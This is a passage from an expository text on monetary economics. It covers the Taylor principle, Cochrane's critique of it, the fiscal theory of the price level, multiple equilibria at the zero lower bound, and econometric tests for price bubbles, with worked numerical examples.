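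The principle also helps people learn the stable path. In *Learning about Monetary Policy Rules*, Bullard and Mitra (2002) applied the E-stability test to rules of this kind and found that the rules most reliably associated with both determinacy and learnability respond actively to inflation and only slightly to other variables. This is because the model multiplies errors in people's beliefs about average output and inflation by the inverses of the roots in the table. For φπ = 1.5, these inverses are 0.67 and 0.90, so the errors shrink as people revise their beliefs. For φπ = 0.8, one of them is 1.02, so part of the error grows.

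This test assumes that people look only one period ahead. In *Learning about Monetary Policy Rules when Long-Horizon Expectations Matter*, Preston found that the Taylor principle still ensures convergence when people's decisions depend on forecasts many periods into the future.

### Estimates of American policy

Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler (2000) used the principle to explain why American inflation was high in the 1970s and low afterwards. They estimated how strongly the Federal Reserve's interest rate responded to expected inflation before and after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. For each percentage point rise in expected inflation, the rate rose by less than one point before Volcker and by well over one point after he took office. They inferred that policy in the 1970s left the economy open to self-fulfilling inflation, and that the change in policy ended this vulnerability.

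Lubik and Schorfheide (2004) estimated a full New Keynesian model, including versions with sunspots, and also concluded that policy had allowed indeterminacy before 1979 but not after 1982. Their approach works because indeterminacy can make inflation more persistent. In the one-equation model with φ = 0.8, if sunspots are the only disturbance, today's inflation explains 64% of the variation in next period's inflation, compared with none when φ = 1.5 and policy disturbances are unpredictable.

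Fujiwara and Hirose (2011) use this difference in *Indeterminacy and Forecastability* to explain why forecasting models performed worse during the Great Moderation, the calm period that began in the 1980s, than in the volatile years before it. An economy with many stable paths can have richer dynamics that forecasting models can exploit. The decline in forecasting performance is consistent with a change from indeterminacy to determinacy, though changes in the economy's shocks could also have made it harder to forecast.

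The estimates are large enough to warrant caution. Clarida, Galí and Gertler's later coefficients range from 2.15 to 3.13. Cochrane calculates that, with these coefficients, the Fed would raise its rate by 21.5 to 31.3 percentage points if inflation rose ten points, back to its level of the late 1970s.

### Responding to forecasts

Central banks often respond to forecasts of inflation because their policies take time to work. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) studied a bank that relies on private forecasts, which it could obtain from professional forecasters or infer from asset prices. These forecasts depend on the policy the bank will choose after seeing them. Bernanke and Woodford found that rules that respond to private forecasts are particularly susceptible to indeterminacy, and that strict targeting of those forecasts is typically inconsistent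 with any rational expectations equilibrium. If the policy succeeded, the forecasts would always equal the target and so would not reveal which shocks the bank needed to offset. They concluded that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own structural model.

McCallum, by contrast, saw no danger in a strong response to inflation forecasts. He replaced the bank's rule in a New Keynesian model with i(t) = μ·E[π(t+1)] and made an unpredictable change in spending, v, the only shock. With κ = 0.3, the MSV solution is y = v and π = 0.3v. Expected inflation is always zero in this solution, so the bank never moves its rate and μ has no effect. Other stable solutions appear when μ is above about 14, but McCallum considered them irrelevant in practice.

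As an example of the other solutions, let μ be 15, and suppose that a sunspot raises inflation to one point above target while people expect it to be 0.63 points below target next period. The bank cuts its nominal rate by about 9.5 points in response to the forecast, and the real rate falls by about 8.8 points. Output rises to 5.4% above normal, which is just enough to produce the assumed one-point rise in today's inflation. The forecast is correct on average, and the deviations fade over time.

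No central bank responds this strongly, so with these parameters the problem does not affect ordinary rules, but it does affect strict targeting, which McCallum treats as similar to a rule with a very large μ. Learnability gives his view some support. For μ = 15, the model multiplies errors in people's beliefs about average output and inflation by −0.62 and −1.59. Both are below 1, so people can learn the MSV solution. In *Determinacy, Learnability, and Plausibility in Monetary Policy Analysis*, McCallum therefore argues that a single plausible solution may exist even when many are stable.

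However, learning does not exclude the sunspots. According to Evans and McGough, if expectations feed back with a coefficient below −1 in a one-variable model, people can learn sunspot solutions when their forecasting rule has the right form. The coefficient here is −1.59, so sunspots may also be learnable in this model, although their result does not directly cover models with two variables.

*Implementing Optimal Policy through Inflation-Forecast Targeting* (Svensson and Woodford, 2003) found that a suitably designed forecast-targeting rule can achieve the best outcome for society, so Woodford's earlier warning does not apply to every policy that uses forecasts.

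### Cochrane's case against the principle

The Taylor principle selects one inflation path only if economists can discard the explosive ones, and Cochrane argues that economics gives them no grounds for doing so. The transversality condition limits the growth of real wealth, but inflation can explode without affecting real wealth.

New Keynesian models usually assume that the government adjusts taxes to repay its debt at any price level. Suppose real debt is 100 and the real interest rate is 5%. If the government collects about 4.76 in taxes net of spending, the remaining 95.24 grows back to 100 by next year. It can repeat this every year, however fast prices rise. Households have the same consumption and real wealth as they would with stable prices. Nobody has a reason to act differently, so the path on which inflation reaches 58 points and keeps rising is also an equilibrium. Hyperinflations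 have also occurred.

Michael Woodford defended the standard solution in 2003, arguing that the economy could move to an explosive path only if people began to expect inflation ever further from target, and that such a large change in expectations would not easily occur. Cochrane answers that a small event can reasonably change expectations a great deal, as when a waiter trips and everyone expects the plates to crash. In the model, people also know that the central bank will raise its rate more than one for one with inflation forever, whatever happens. Cochrane says he would confidently expect hyperinflation in such a world, and that anyone who finds this forecast unreasonable does not believe the model. Woodford's argument may still describe how people behave, but it is then a hypothesis about their expectations that the model's equations do not imply.

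#### Threats to stop inflation

Some economists try to exclude explosive paths by adding a promise to the bank's rule. Suppose φ is 1.5 and the government promises to fix the value of its currency in gold once inflation passes 50%. If inflation starts at 1%, it reaches about 58% after ten periods and then stops. People can forecast all of this correctly in every period, so the promise ends the inflation without excluding the path.

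In Woodford's version, the promise does exclude the path, but only because the bank keeps following its interest-rate rule after the switch to gold. The rule would set the nominal rate more than 86 points above r, while stable prices require it to equal r. The rate cannot meet both conditions, so no equilibrium exists at that date, and people cannot expect to arrive there. Cochrane calls this a threat to blow up the economy. It is hard to believe that a government would carry out this threat when it could stop the inflation without doing so.

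The threat also gives individual households no reason to change their behavior, because no single household can affect the inflation rate. In a two-player game, by contrast, a player can avoid a threatened punishment by behaving differently.

Cochrane accepts one kind of promise, a government's commitment to return prices to their original level, as Britain did when it went back to gold at the old rate after wars. People would know that taxes backed their money, so they would want to hold it from the start, and the inflation would never begin. He does not think anyone expects this of governments today.

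#### Estimating an unobserved response

Cochrane's objection to the American estimates is that they cannot reveal φ. Add to the bank's rule a disturbance x, such as a response to a financial crisis, that fades at rate ρ. The one-equation model becomes E[π(t+1)] = φπ(t) + x(t), and its only non-explosive solution when φ is above 1 is

π(t) = −x(t)/(φ − ρ).

Inflation then fades at the same rate as x, so people expect inflation of ρπ(t) next period, and the nominal rate is r + ρπ(t). An economist who estimates how the interest rate varies with inflation will find ρ instead of φ. The table shows three economies that produce the same data.

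| φ | Cause of the movement | Inflation | Interest rate minus r | Share of the deviation left next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Policy disturbance of 0.8 | −1 | −0.7 | 70% |
| 3 | Policy disturbance of 2.3 | −1 | −0.7 | 70% |
| 0.7 | Sunspot of −1 | −1 | −0.7 | 70% |

The bank follows the Taylor principle in the first two economies and violates it in the third. An economist who sees only inflation and interest rates cannot tell the three economies apart, because φ describes how the bank would respond if inflation left the stable path, and inflation never leaves it. This also casts doubt on Lubik and Schorfheide's test for indeterminacy.

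Estimating φ therefore requires assumptions about x. Clarida, Galí and Gertler's 2000 rule has no policy disturbance, and an earlier version of their work assumed that disturbances do not persist. Cochrane doubts that assumption because commentators accused the Fed of departing from its usual rule for years in the mid-2000s. He also constructed an example in which φ is always 1.1, but the estimated response rises, as it did in the American data, because the central bank gets better at following changes in the natural rate. By this account, the estimates could reflect better policy without showing that it eliminated sunspots.

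### Learning without threats

Evans and McGough grant that Cochrane's argument has merit if people have perfect foresight, but they reject rational expectations as a starting point. In their account, people first forecast inflation from past data. They then decide how much to buy and save, and markets determine prices. Afterwards, people revise their forecasting rule. Each step leads to one outcome, so there is only one path.

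In the one-equation model, inflation is 1/φ times the forecast. If φ is 1.5 and people expect inflation of one point, actual inflation is 0.67 points. If they then expect 0.67, inflation is 0.44, and it continues towards zero. If φ is 0.8, a forecast of one point produces inflation of 1.25, and a forecast of 1.25 produces about 1.56. The Taylor principle works here by weakening the effect of forecasts on inflation, without the bank having to threaten hyperinflation. This is closer to the central bankers' explanation.

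People can learn to forecast inflation from past data without knowing φ, so they do not need to solve Cochrane's problem of estimating it. Evans and McGough also cite Chevillon, Massmann and Mavroeidis (2010), who show that an outside economist can estimate φ if the data come from people who are still learning, because their changing forecasts move inflation in ways that reveal the bank's response. This result does not validate the earlier estimates, which economists interpreted with models that assume rational expectations.

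Evans and McGough applied the same test to a central bank that does not respond to inflation. They simulated a New Keynesian economy in which the interest rate rises by 2% for five periods and then returns to normal. The model has a solution in which inflation and output stay bounded, but people whose initial beliefs are slightly wrong move steadily away from it.

Their reply is a persuasive explanation of why inflation might stay near its target, but it depends on a particular theory of how people forecast. Under strict rational expectations, all of Cochrane's paths remain possible.

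### Fiscal policy and the price level

Cochrane's own alternative is the fiscal theory of the price level. It starts from an equation that values government debt like a share, with budget surpluses in place of dividends:

face value of debt / price level = present value of expected real surpluses.

The surpluses exclude interest payments. If the government owes $100 and people expect surpluses worth 100 baskets of goods, the price level is $1 a basket. If they come to expect surpluses worth only 80 baskets, the price level rises to $1.25.

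In the standard New Keynesian model, taxes adjust until this equation holds at any price level, so it does not determine prices. In the fiscal theory, the government does not adjust surpluses this way, so prices have to move instead. At a price level of $1, people who hold $100 of bonds backed by only 80 baskets would try to sell them and buy goods, which would push prices up to $1.25. A wrong price level would make the real value of debt explode, which the transversality condition does exclude.

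The central bank can still control expected inflation by setting the nominal interest rate, while news about surpluses determines how far actual inflation differs from what people expected. In the one-equation model, this news replaces the sunspots that could otherwise move inflation.

Eric Leeper showed in 1991 how monetary and fiscal policy interact. If surpluses do not respond to debt, the debt equation adds an unstable root equal to 1 plus the real interest rate. The table shows the number of roots above 1, with the price level as the only jump variable.

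| φ | Do taxes adjust to repay debt? | Unstable roots | Stable paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Yes | 1 | One |
| 0.8 | Yes | 0 | Infinitely many |
| 0.8 | No | 1 | One |
| 1.5 | No | 2 | Generally none |

The same value of φ can therefore give one stable path or many, depending on what people expect about taxes. In the third row, the bank can violate the Taylor principle and inflation will still have a unique path.

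McCallum rejects the fiscal theory as an account of actual prices, arguing that adopting it means accepting a bubble solution, because an MSV solution with the traditional link between money and prices is also available. Cochrane would answer that the valuation equation excludes other price levels once the government has fixed its surpluses. They disagree partly about whether governments behave this way, and Cochrane acknowledges that data on debt and prices do not settle the question. If inflation rises and surpluses later fall, the inflation may have led the government to cut taxes, or people may have expected the tax cuts and bid up prices in advance.

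### The inflation of 2021–2023

The Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, when American consumer prices were rising by more than 8% a year. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022 and fell to about 3% a year later. The Fed's rate remained below inflation until the spring of 2023, when inflation had already fallen by almost half. In the older backward-looking model, such a weak response should have let inflation keep rising.

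Cochrane and other supporters of the fiscal theory attribute the inflation surge to about $5 trillion of pandemic spending that people did not expect later surpluses to cover. A single such loss of confidence raises the price level once. If firms change prices slowly, the rise takes a few years and then ends, even if the central bank does little.

A defender of the Taylor principle can reply that the response people expected matters more than the interest rate in any one year. If people believed the Fed would eventually raise rates enough, its delay was a temporary disturbance to a rule that still satisfied the principle. Energy prices and supply shortages also pushed inflation up and then eased, which fits either theory. We cannot tell from the interest rates and prices of those years what people believed the Fed would have done if inflation had kept rising.

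## Checking for other equilibria far from the steady state

Under the Taylor principle, only one inflation path stays close to the central bank's target. If a root is above 1 at the target, a path that starts slightly off target moves away from it, but the root alone doesn't determine where the path goes. In a linear model, it moves away forever. In a non-linear model, it can settle somewhere else. If it does, an economist who discards it as explosive is excluding a bounded path on which every forecast is correct.

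### A second steady state at the lower bound

Interest rates cannot fall far below zero, because people can hold cash instead of bonds. Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (1999), in *The Perils of Taylor Rules*, showed that this limit typically creates a second steady state in an economy whose central bank follows the Taylor principle. Suppose that the real interest rate is 2%, the inflation target is 2%, φ is 1.5 and the nominal rate cannot fall below zero. In percent, the bank sets

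i(t) = max(0, 4 + 1.5(π(t) − 2)).

Expected inflation equals the nominal rate minus the real rate, so

E[π(t+1)] = max(−2, 2 + 1.5(π(t) − 2)).

If inflation is 2%, people expect it to stay there. The same is true at −2%, where the central bank has cut its rate to zero and falling prices give savers their real return of 2%. If inflation starts at 1.9%, it can follow a path down to −2%.

| Period | Inflation (%) | Nominal interest rate (%) |
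|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 3.24 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 2.29 |
| 8 | −0.56 | 0.16 |
| 9 | −1.84 | 0 |
| 10 | −2.00 | 0 |

Starting closer to the target only delays the fall. Inflation reaches −2% after 15 periods if it starts at 1.99%, and after 38 if it starts a millionth of a point below target. Infinitely many bounded paths therefore start within any given distance of the target, however small, even though the model satisfies the Blanchard–Kahn conditions there, with one unstable root (1.5) and one jump variable.

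At −2% the interest rate no longer responds to inflation, so the root is zero and sunspots are possible. Inflation could be −1% or −3% each period, depending on a coin toss. The bank would keep its rate at zero in both cases, and people would correctly expect −2% on average.

The existence of a second steady state does not depend on these numbers. The line r + π gives the nominal rate consistent with constant inflation. Just below the target, the bank's rule lies beneath this line because the rule is steeper. At π = −r the line has fallen to zero, and the rule cannot be below zero, so a continuous rule must meet the line again in between. Benhabib and colleagues note that even a rule with jumps must meet it again, provided the bank never raises its rate as inflation falls.

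Similar paths appear in a model with slow-moving prices, an inflation target of 4.2%, a real rate of 1.8% and an interest rate that responds to inflation with a coefficient of 1.5 at the target. The other steady state had inflation of 0.7%. On the path between the two, inflation never rose above 5.7%, and it could fluctuate around the target for a long time before falling. The path remained with a coefficient of 2 or with much more flexible prices.

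An economist who studies the calm part of such a path could easily conclude that the economy is stable. In the one-equation model, suppose there is a 5% chance each period of a sunspot that makes everybody expect permanent deflation. Until it arrives, after 20 periods on average, inflation stays at 1.64% and the interest rate at 3.45%. The economist could not tell from those data that inflation will fall to −2%.

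### Hyperinflation with a constant money supply

Prices can also rise away from their normal level. In *Speculative Hyperinflations in Maximizing Models*, Obstfeld and Rogoff (1983) asked whether prices could explode just because people expected them to, even if the government printed no more money. In their model, people value money for its convenience as well as for what it will buy later.

Let m be the real value of the money stock, with a normal level of 1, and let b(m) be the convenience of holding a dollar for one period, as a share of the dollar's value. People are willing to hold the existing money if

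m(t)·(1 − b(m(t))) = β·m(t+1),

where β is the discount factor. For an invented example, let β be 0.95 and b(m) be 0.5 − 0.45m, so that money becomes more useful as it becomes scarcer. The root at m = 1 is about 1.47, and m can jump, so the local count again gives a unique path.

There is also a steady state at m = 0, where money is worthless. If prices start 11% above normal, m is 0.9 and then shrinks every period. After ten periods prices are almost 15 times their normal level, and inflation approaches 90% a period. People still hold money along this path because the little real money that remains is very convenient. Paths that start with m above 1 are not equilibria, because m would grow without limit and violate the transversality condition.

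Obstfeld and Rogoff proved that preferences alone exclude these hyperinflations only if m·b(m) stays above zero as m shrinks towards zero. Under that condition, no finite amount of extra consumption could compensate a person for having no money, which they considered unreasonable. Obstfeld and Rogoff (2021) still held that there is no reasonable way to rule out speculative hyperinflation if a currency has no backing at all.

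In their model, a small amount of backing is enough to rule out hyperinflation. Suppose the government promises to buy back money for real assets at a tenth of its normal value. Once prices reach ten times their normal level, a dollar cannot lose any more value. Its future value is then worth at least 95% of its current value, and its convenience is worth at least another 45%. Everybody would want more dollars at that price, so the market could not clear. Nobody can therefore expect prices to get that high, so the hyperinflation cannot begin. The government needs enough reserves to buy the whole money stock at the guaranteed price, but never has to use them. Even a small probability that it would honour the promise is sufficient.

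The argument relies on the government buying dollars at the guaranteed price without selling any. Cochrane considers such limits on the money supply implausible. If the government also sold dollars at that price, people would buy them until m returned to 1, and prices would stay at ten times their old level. Like the earlier promise to fix the currency's value in gold, this policy would end the hyperinflation without ruling it out.

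### Several solutions, or none

A lower bound can also leave a model with no solution. Suppose the real rate is permanently −3% and the inflation target is still 2%. Even at a nominal rate of zero, people must expect inflation of 3%. That is above target, so the bank raises its rate, which requires expected inflation of 3.5%, then 4.25%, and so on without limit.

*The unbearable lightness of equilibria in a low interest rate environment* (Ascari and Mavroeidis, 2021) studies when such failures occur. One of its models is the inflation model with a temporary shock. Suppose the shock lowers the real rate from 2% to 1% and has an 80% chance of continuing each period. Once it ends, the real rate returns to 2% permanently. If φ is 1.5 and the target is 2%, there are four solutions in which inflation depends only on whether the shock is present.

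| Inflation during the shock (%) | Interest rate during the shock (%) | Inflation afterwards (%) | Interest rate afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 1.86 | 2 | 4 |
| −1.75 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| −0.57 | 0.14 | −2 | 0 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Economists usually study the solution with inflation of −1.75%, in which the bank's rate is zero during the shock and returns to normal afterwards. But if the real rate falls to 0% instead of 1%, the model has no bounded solution. If the bank's rate were zero and people expected inflation to return to target later, inflation would be −0.5%, and the bank's rule would require a rate of 0.25%, not zero. If the bank followed its rule and ignored the bound, inflation would be −0.86% and the rule would require a negative rate, which the bound rules out. Expecting deflation after the shock does not produce a bounded solution either.

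Ascari and Mavroeidis call all four solutions in the table MSV solutions, because each uses only the current shock as a state variable. McCallum's stricter definition guarantees uniqueness only in linear models. If the shock can take k values, there can be up to 2ᵏ MSV solutions, and a version with three values had eight. For the temporary shock above, the model has exactly one MSV solution for shocks of every size only if φ is below 0.8, which violates the Taylor principle and allows sunspots again.

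Economists who keep φ above 1 therefore have to assume that large shocks never occur. If there are several shocks, the largest possible value of one depends on the current values of the others, so economists must also give up their usual assumption that shocks are independent. Ascari and Mavroeidis doubt that such restrictions have a sensible economic interpretation.

The choice of solution can also change the policy advice. Standard New Keynesian solutions predict a deep recession at the lower bound and a large benefit from even useless government spending. Cochrane (2013), in *The New-Keynesian Liquidity Trap*, found that choosing other equilibria overturned these predictions with the same path of interest rates.

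### Whether people could learn to expect deflation

Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen (2018), in *Does the New Keynesian Model Have a Uniqueness Problem?*, suggest that multiple equilibria are a substantive problem for fiscal policy only if they give different answers and there is no compelling way to choose among them. McCallum's criterion for choosing is learnability. McCallum (2003), in *Multiple-Solution Indeterminacies in Monetary Policy Analysis*, concluded that only one solution is plausible, so policymakers need not worry about the deflation trap.

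In the one-equation model, people who expect inflation of −1.9% instead of −2% find that it is −0.6%. If they then expect −0.6%, inflation is 0.27%, and further revisions take them to the 2% target. Even a small error in this direction leads people out of the trap.

An error in the other direction is more troubling. People who expect prices to fall by more than 2% a period would rather hold cash than bonds even at an interest rate of zero, so the one-equation model has no outcome for them. In the three-equation New Keynesian model with the earlier parameters, suppose that people expect inflation of −3% and output 0.2% below normal. With the interest rate at zero, inflation is −3.09% and output is 1.2% below normal. If people then forecast those figures, inflation falls to −3.29% and output to 2.3% below normal. The deflation steady state is still not learnable, as McCallum argued, but learning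 leads to a deepening slump instead of to the target. His reply weakens the case for a permanent trap but doesn't show that pessimistic forecasts are harmless.

### Changing policy in the trap

A central bank could try to remove the second steady state by raising its rate when inflation becomes negative. Benhabib and colleagues considered such behaviour implausible, and it too would end deflation without ruling it out. If the bank promises a rate of 4% whenever inflation is below zero, −2% is no longer a steady state, because a nominal rate of 4% requires expected inflation of 2%. But the path from 1.9% still falls to −0.56% in period eight before returning to 2%.

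A fiscal commitment can exclude the trap. Suppose people expect the government to keep its debt at $100 during the deflation, without raising taxes to pay it off. Falling prices then make the debt's real value grow at the real interest rate, and the transversality condition excludes such growth. The commitment works only if people believe it, and it may not exclude every unwanted path. Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohe and Uribe (2004), in *Chaotic Interest Rate Rules*, found that fiscal policies proposed against liquidity traps were unlikely to prevent the chaotic paths that interest-rate rules can also produce.

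Central banks can also buy long-term bonds when they cannot cut short-term rates. With φ at 1.5, Ascari and Mavroeidis find that an MSV solution exists for shocks of any size if these purchases are more than two-thirds as effective as the missing rate cuts. They cite a US estimate of about three-quarters. In the inflation model, the effective response when the bound binds would then be 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13. Because this is greater than 1, there would be no second steady state. Paths that start below target would explode downwards, and the earlier dispute over whether economists can discard explosive inflation paths would return.

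### Quiet inflation in Japan and the United States

Japan kept its short-term interest rate close to zero for most of the period from 1999 to 2021, while consumer price inflation averaged about zero. The Federal Reserve did the same from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, while American prices other than food and energy rose by roughly 0.5% to 2.5% a year.

Benhabib and colleagues mentioned Japan in 1999 as a possible case of self-fulfilling deflation. Japan's later experience fits their low-inflation steady state if its real interest rate was also about zero. The United States is harder to fit because, with the numbers used here, the central bank cuts its rate to zero only if inflation falls below about −0.67%, and American inflation stayed above that. The Fed was also responding to high unemployment, which the one-equation rule leaves out.

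Cochrane later took the calm in both countries as evidence against the deflationary spiral that older backward-looking models predict at the lower bound and against the sunspot volatility that New Keynesian models allow there. The calm is stronger evidence against the spiral than against indeterminacy, because a model with many stable paths allows sunspots without requiring them. Both central banks also bought bonds on a large scale, so policy may have kept responding to inflation while short-term rates stayed near zero.

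### Searching beyond one steady state

The simplest check is to plot the whole response function. The curve max(−2, 2 + 1.5(π − 2)) meets the diagonal twice, whereas its tangent at the target meets it once. Similarly, the slope of the startup founder's response function at 0.1 does not reveal the other self-consistent answers at 0.8 and 0.9. The plot should cover every value the variable could take, including those at which a constraint binds.

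Larger models require a numerical search. OccBin, a toolkit for Dynare, guesses the periods in which a constraint binds, solves the model and checks the guess, but it returns only one solution. *Simulating multiple equilibria in rational expectations models with occasionally-binding constraints* (Hatcher, 2025) extends the method to try many guesses and store every path that passes the check. In a New Keynesian model whose central bank responds to inflation and to changes in output, Hatcher found one path that never reaches the lower bound and another on which pessimistic expectations push the economy to it, even though the Blanchard–Kahn conditions held away from the bound. Targeting the price level instead of inflation shrank the range of parameters for which both paths exist, but did not eliminate it.

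Hatcher's method assumes that the economy eventually leaves the bound for good, so it would miss every path that ends at −2%. An economist should therefore repeat the search with different end points as well as different starting values. Simulations from many starting values can also reveal cycles, which a search for steady states would miss. In the sticky-price model of Benhabib and colleagues, paths that start near the target can settle into a cycle around it.

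Any claim of uniqueness should state the region it covers. In the worked example, 2% inflation is the only bounded path on which inflation never falls below about −0.67%.

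## Testing price data for a bubble

Testing McCallum's hypothesis that markets generally follow the fundamental path requires market data. These data usually include prices and some fundamentals, such as dividends or the money supply, but no separate measure of a bubble, so economists have to assume something about the price that fundamentals alone would produce. The earliest tests required a complete model of that price, and later tests have required less.

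### The German hyperinflation

McCallum credits Robert Flood and Peter Garber with pioneering these tests. In *Market Fundamentals versus Price-Level Bubbles* (1980), they used Cagan's model of money demand to test whether a bubble had contributed to the German hyperinflation of the early 1920s. If α is −4, as before, and a period is one month, a bubble in the logarithm of the price level has to grow by 25% a month. A bubble that initially raised prices by only 0.1% would multiply them by about 22 within three years. Flood and Garber estimated the bubble's initial size along with the rest of the model. Their null hypothesis, the claim they were trying to reject, was that this size was zero, and they did not reject it with the German data.

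The test depends heavily on the last few months of data. If the bubble grows by 25% a month and random errors are equally large throughout, the final five months contain about 89% of the information about the bubble's initial size, no matter how much earlier data the economist adds. The test also checks only for a bubble that exists from the first month and never bursts.

Casella (1989), in *Rational bubbles in the German hyperinflation*, points out that the early tests shared the assumption that influences on money demand other than expected inflation follow a random walk, so nobody can predict their changes. If Germans were gradually learning to do without marks for reasons unrelated to expected inflation, money demand would have a predictable downward trend, and an economist could mistake its effect on prices for a bubble.

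Germans may also have expected a monetary reform that had not yet happened. Blackburn and Sola (1996), in *Market Fundamentals versus Speculative Bubbles*, tried to separate such expectations from bubbles. They estimated a regime-switching model and removed expected changes in fundamentals.

Pavlidis, Paya and Peel, in *A New Test for Rational Speculative Bubbles using Forward Exchange Rates*, test for bubbles without specifying how fundamentals behave. A forward exchange rate is a price that traders agree today for currency they will exchange later, so it contains information about their forecasts. While a bubble survives, those forecasts are too low, because they allow for a crash that has not occurred. However, traders could make a similar run of errors if they expected a reform month after month and it did not happen.

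### Comparing prices with dividends

Share prices have a much longer record. Robert Shiller's *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981) compared them with hindsight prices, meaning the present value of the dividends that companies later paid. If the actual price is the best forecast of the hindsight price, the forecast error is unrelated to the price, and

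variance of hindsight price = variance of actual price + variance of forecast error.

The actual price therefore cannot vary more than the hindsight price. If a coin toss will determine whether a share is worth 80 or 120, its hindsight price is 80 or 120, but its price before the toss is always 100. Shiller tested the hypothesis that share prices equal expected dividends discounted at a constant rate. Using about a century of American data, he found that prices were five to thirteen times too volatile.

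This result does not establish a bubble. Investors may discount dividends at different rates in good and bad times. Companies also try to keep dividends smooth, so the dividends they paid may vary less than investors reasonably thought they might.

Another difficulty is that most of a share's dividends are paid after the data end. An economist therefore has to give the share a final value, and some versions of the test use its actual final price, which includes any bubble. The expected present value of that final bubble equals the size of the bubble today, so the variance bound holds with or without a bubble. If prices violate the bound, something else must be wrong with the model.

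Kenneth West's *A Specification Test for Speculative Bubbles* (1987) instead estimated the effect of dividends on prices in two ways. West first estimated the discount rate from the relation between today's price and next year's price and dividend. This relation holds even if there is a bubble. He combined the discount rate with the usual pattern of dividends to calculate the effect that dividends should have on the fundamental price. He then estimated the effect directly from prices and dividends. His null hypothesis was that the two estimates are equal, and tests on annual American data usually rejected it.

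Suppose the discount rate is 5% and 90% of any unusual change in dividends carries over to the next year. A dividend 1 above normal should then raise the share price by 6. If a direct estimate of this effect is 9.5, the difference could be a bubble. But if investors correctly expect 95% of the change to carry over, the fundamental effect is also 9.5. An error of five percentage points in measuring persistence could therefore look like a large bubble. West's test is better suited to intrinsic bubbles, which move with dividends, than to a bubble driven by coin tosses, which need not change the average effect of dividends on prices.

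### Why collapsing bubbles look stable

Diba and Grossman's *Explosive Rational Bubbles in Stock Prices?* (1988) tested for bubbles by the way they grow, so it did not require an exact estimate of the fundamental price. The yearly changes in a random walk are stationary, but if a bubble grows by 5% a year, its changes also grow by 5% a year, as do the changes of those changes. Diba and Grossman tested whether American share prices were more explosive than dividends over more than a century. The changes in prices appeared stationary, and prices and dividends seemed to move together in the long run, so they concluded that the market had no explosive bubbles.

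In *Pitfalls in Testing for Explosive Bubbles in Asset Prices* (1991), George Evans simulated bubbles that repeatedly grow and partly collapse. The standard tests could not reliably detect them, because such a bubble looks stationary even though its expected future value explodes.

In Evans's model, a bubble starts at 0.5 and grows by 5% a year on average until it reaches 1. After that it grows faster but has a 15% chance each year of falling back to about 0.5. From a size of 1, it either rises to about 1.15 or collapses, for an average of 1.05. The bubble never falls to zero, so Diba and Grossman's argument against restarting bubbles does not apply.

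The tests miss such bubbles because they estimate how a series changes when it is high. Suppose a price exceeds its fundamental value by 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, and then by 1 again. Before the crash, each change equals the previous level, so a line fitted to changes against previous levels has a slope of 1. Including the crash reduces the slope to about −1.2, which suggests that high prices tend to fall back. The slope is always negative if a series rises and then returns to its starting point, however explosive the rise.

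Some economists responded with models that switch between explosive growth and stable behaviour. In *Avoiding the Pitfalls*, Simon van Norden and Robert Vigfusson tried two of these models on bubbles from Evans's model. The tests had a significant ability to detect the bubbles for some parameter values but not all.

### Searching every window

A crash can hide the growth that preceded it, so an economist can look for periods that exclude the crash. Phillips, Wu and Yu developed a test that starts with the first observations and repeatedly adds later ones. The test can detect a first bubble before it bursts, but the crash then stays in the data and can hide the next bubble. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, solved this problem by also varying the date on which the sample starts. The method appeared in a 2015 journal article, *Testing for multiple bubbles*.

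They apply it to the ratio of share prices to dividends, y. For each window of consecutive months, they estimate

y(t) − y(t−1) = α + β·y(t−1) + error,

sometimes adding earlier changes in y. The null hypothesis is that β is zero, so that y is a random walk, possibly with a slight drift. If β is positive, y moves away from its starting level at an increasing rate. Dividing the estimate of β by its standard error gives a test statistic for the window.

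To test a particular month, an economist fixes it as the last month of the window, tries every permitted starting month and records the largest statistic. Repeating this for every final month gives a series of statistics, the largest of which is the overall test statistic for explosive behaviour. With 1,680 months of data and a minimum window of 36 months, this requires about 1.35 million regressions.

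Searching so many windows makes a large statistic more likely by chance. Phillips and colleagues therefore run the same search on simulated random walks without bubbles and use the results to set a higher threshold. They date a bubble from when the monthly statistic first exceeds its threshold to when it falls back below, subject to a minimum duration.

In a simulated series of 400 observations with several collapsing bubbles, the older test's result depended on the starting date. Starting from the first observation, the test gave a statistic of 0.71, too low to reject the null hypothesis even at the 10% level. When the first 200 observations were dropped, the same test detected a bubble at the 5% level. Searching every window raised the statistic to 8.59, above the 1% threshold of 2.71.

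The table gives the percentage of simulations of Evans's model in which each test detected explosive behaviour at the 5% level.

| Parameters | Observations | Starting from the first observation | Searching every window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 100 | 40.8% | 47.8% |
| Yearly | 200 | 63.4% | 78.6% |
| Monthly | 400 | 83.2% | 97.7% |

With a century of yearly data, even the better test misses more than half of these bubbles. The 97.7% detection rate in the last row comes from using a discount rate of about 1.5% a month, or 20% a year, which makes the bubbles grow unusually fast. Reducing the discount rate to about 1% a month lowers the detection rate to 91.0%, and a more ordinary discount rate would presumably lower it further.

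#### Booms and crashes in American shares

Phillips and colleagues applied the test to the S&P 500 share index from January 1871 to December 2010. The overall statistic was 4.21, above the 1% threshold of 3.31. They identified explosive episodes after 1900.

| Period | Event | Main direction of prices |
|---|---|---|
| September 1907 to February 1908 | Banking panic | Down |
| August 1917 to April 1918 | Stock market crash | Down |
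| November 1928 to September 1929 | Boom before the Great Crash | Up |
| September 1954 to April 1956 | Postwar boom | Up |
| July to December 1974 | Stock market crash | Down |
| March 1986 to September 1987 | Boom before Black Monday | Up |
| July 1995 to August 2001 | Dot-com boom and its collapse | Up, then down |
| October 2008 to April 2009 | Subprime mortgage crisis | Down |

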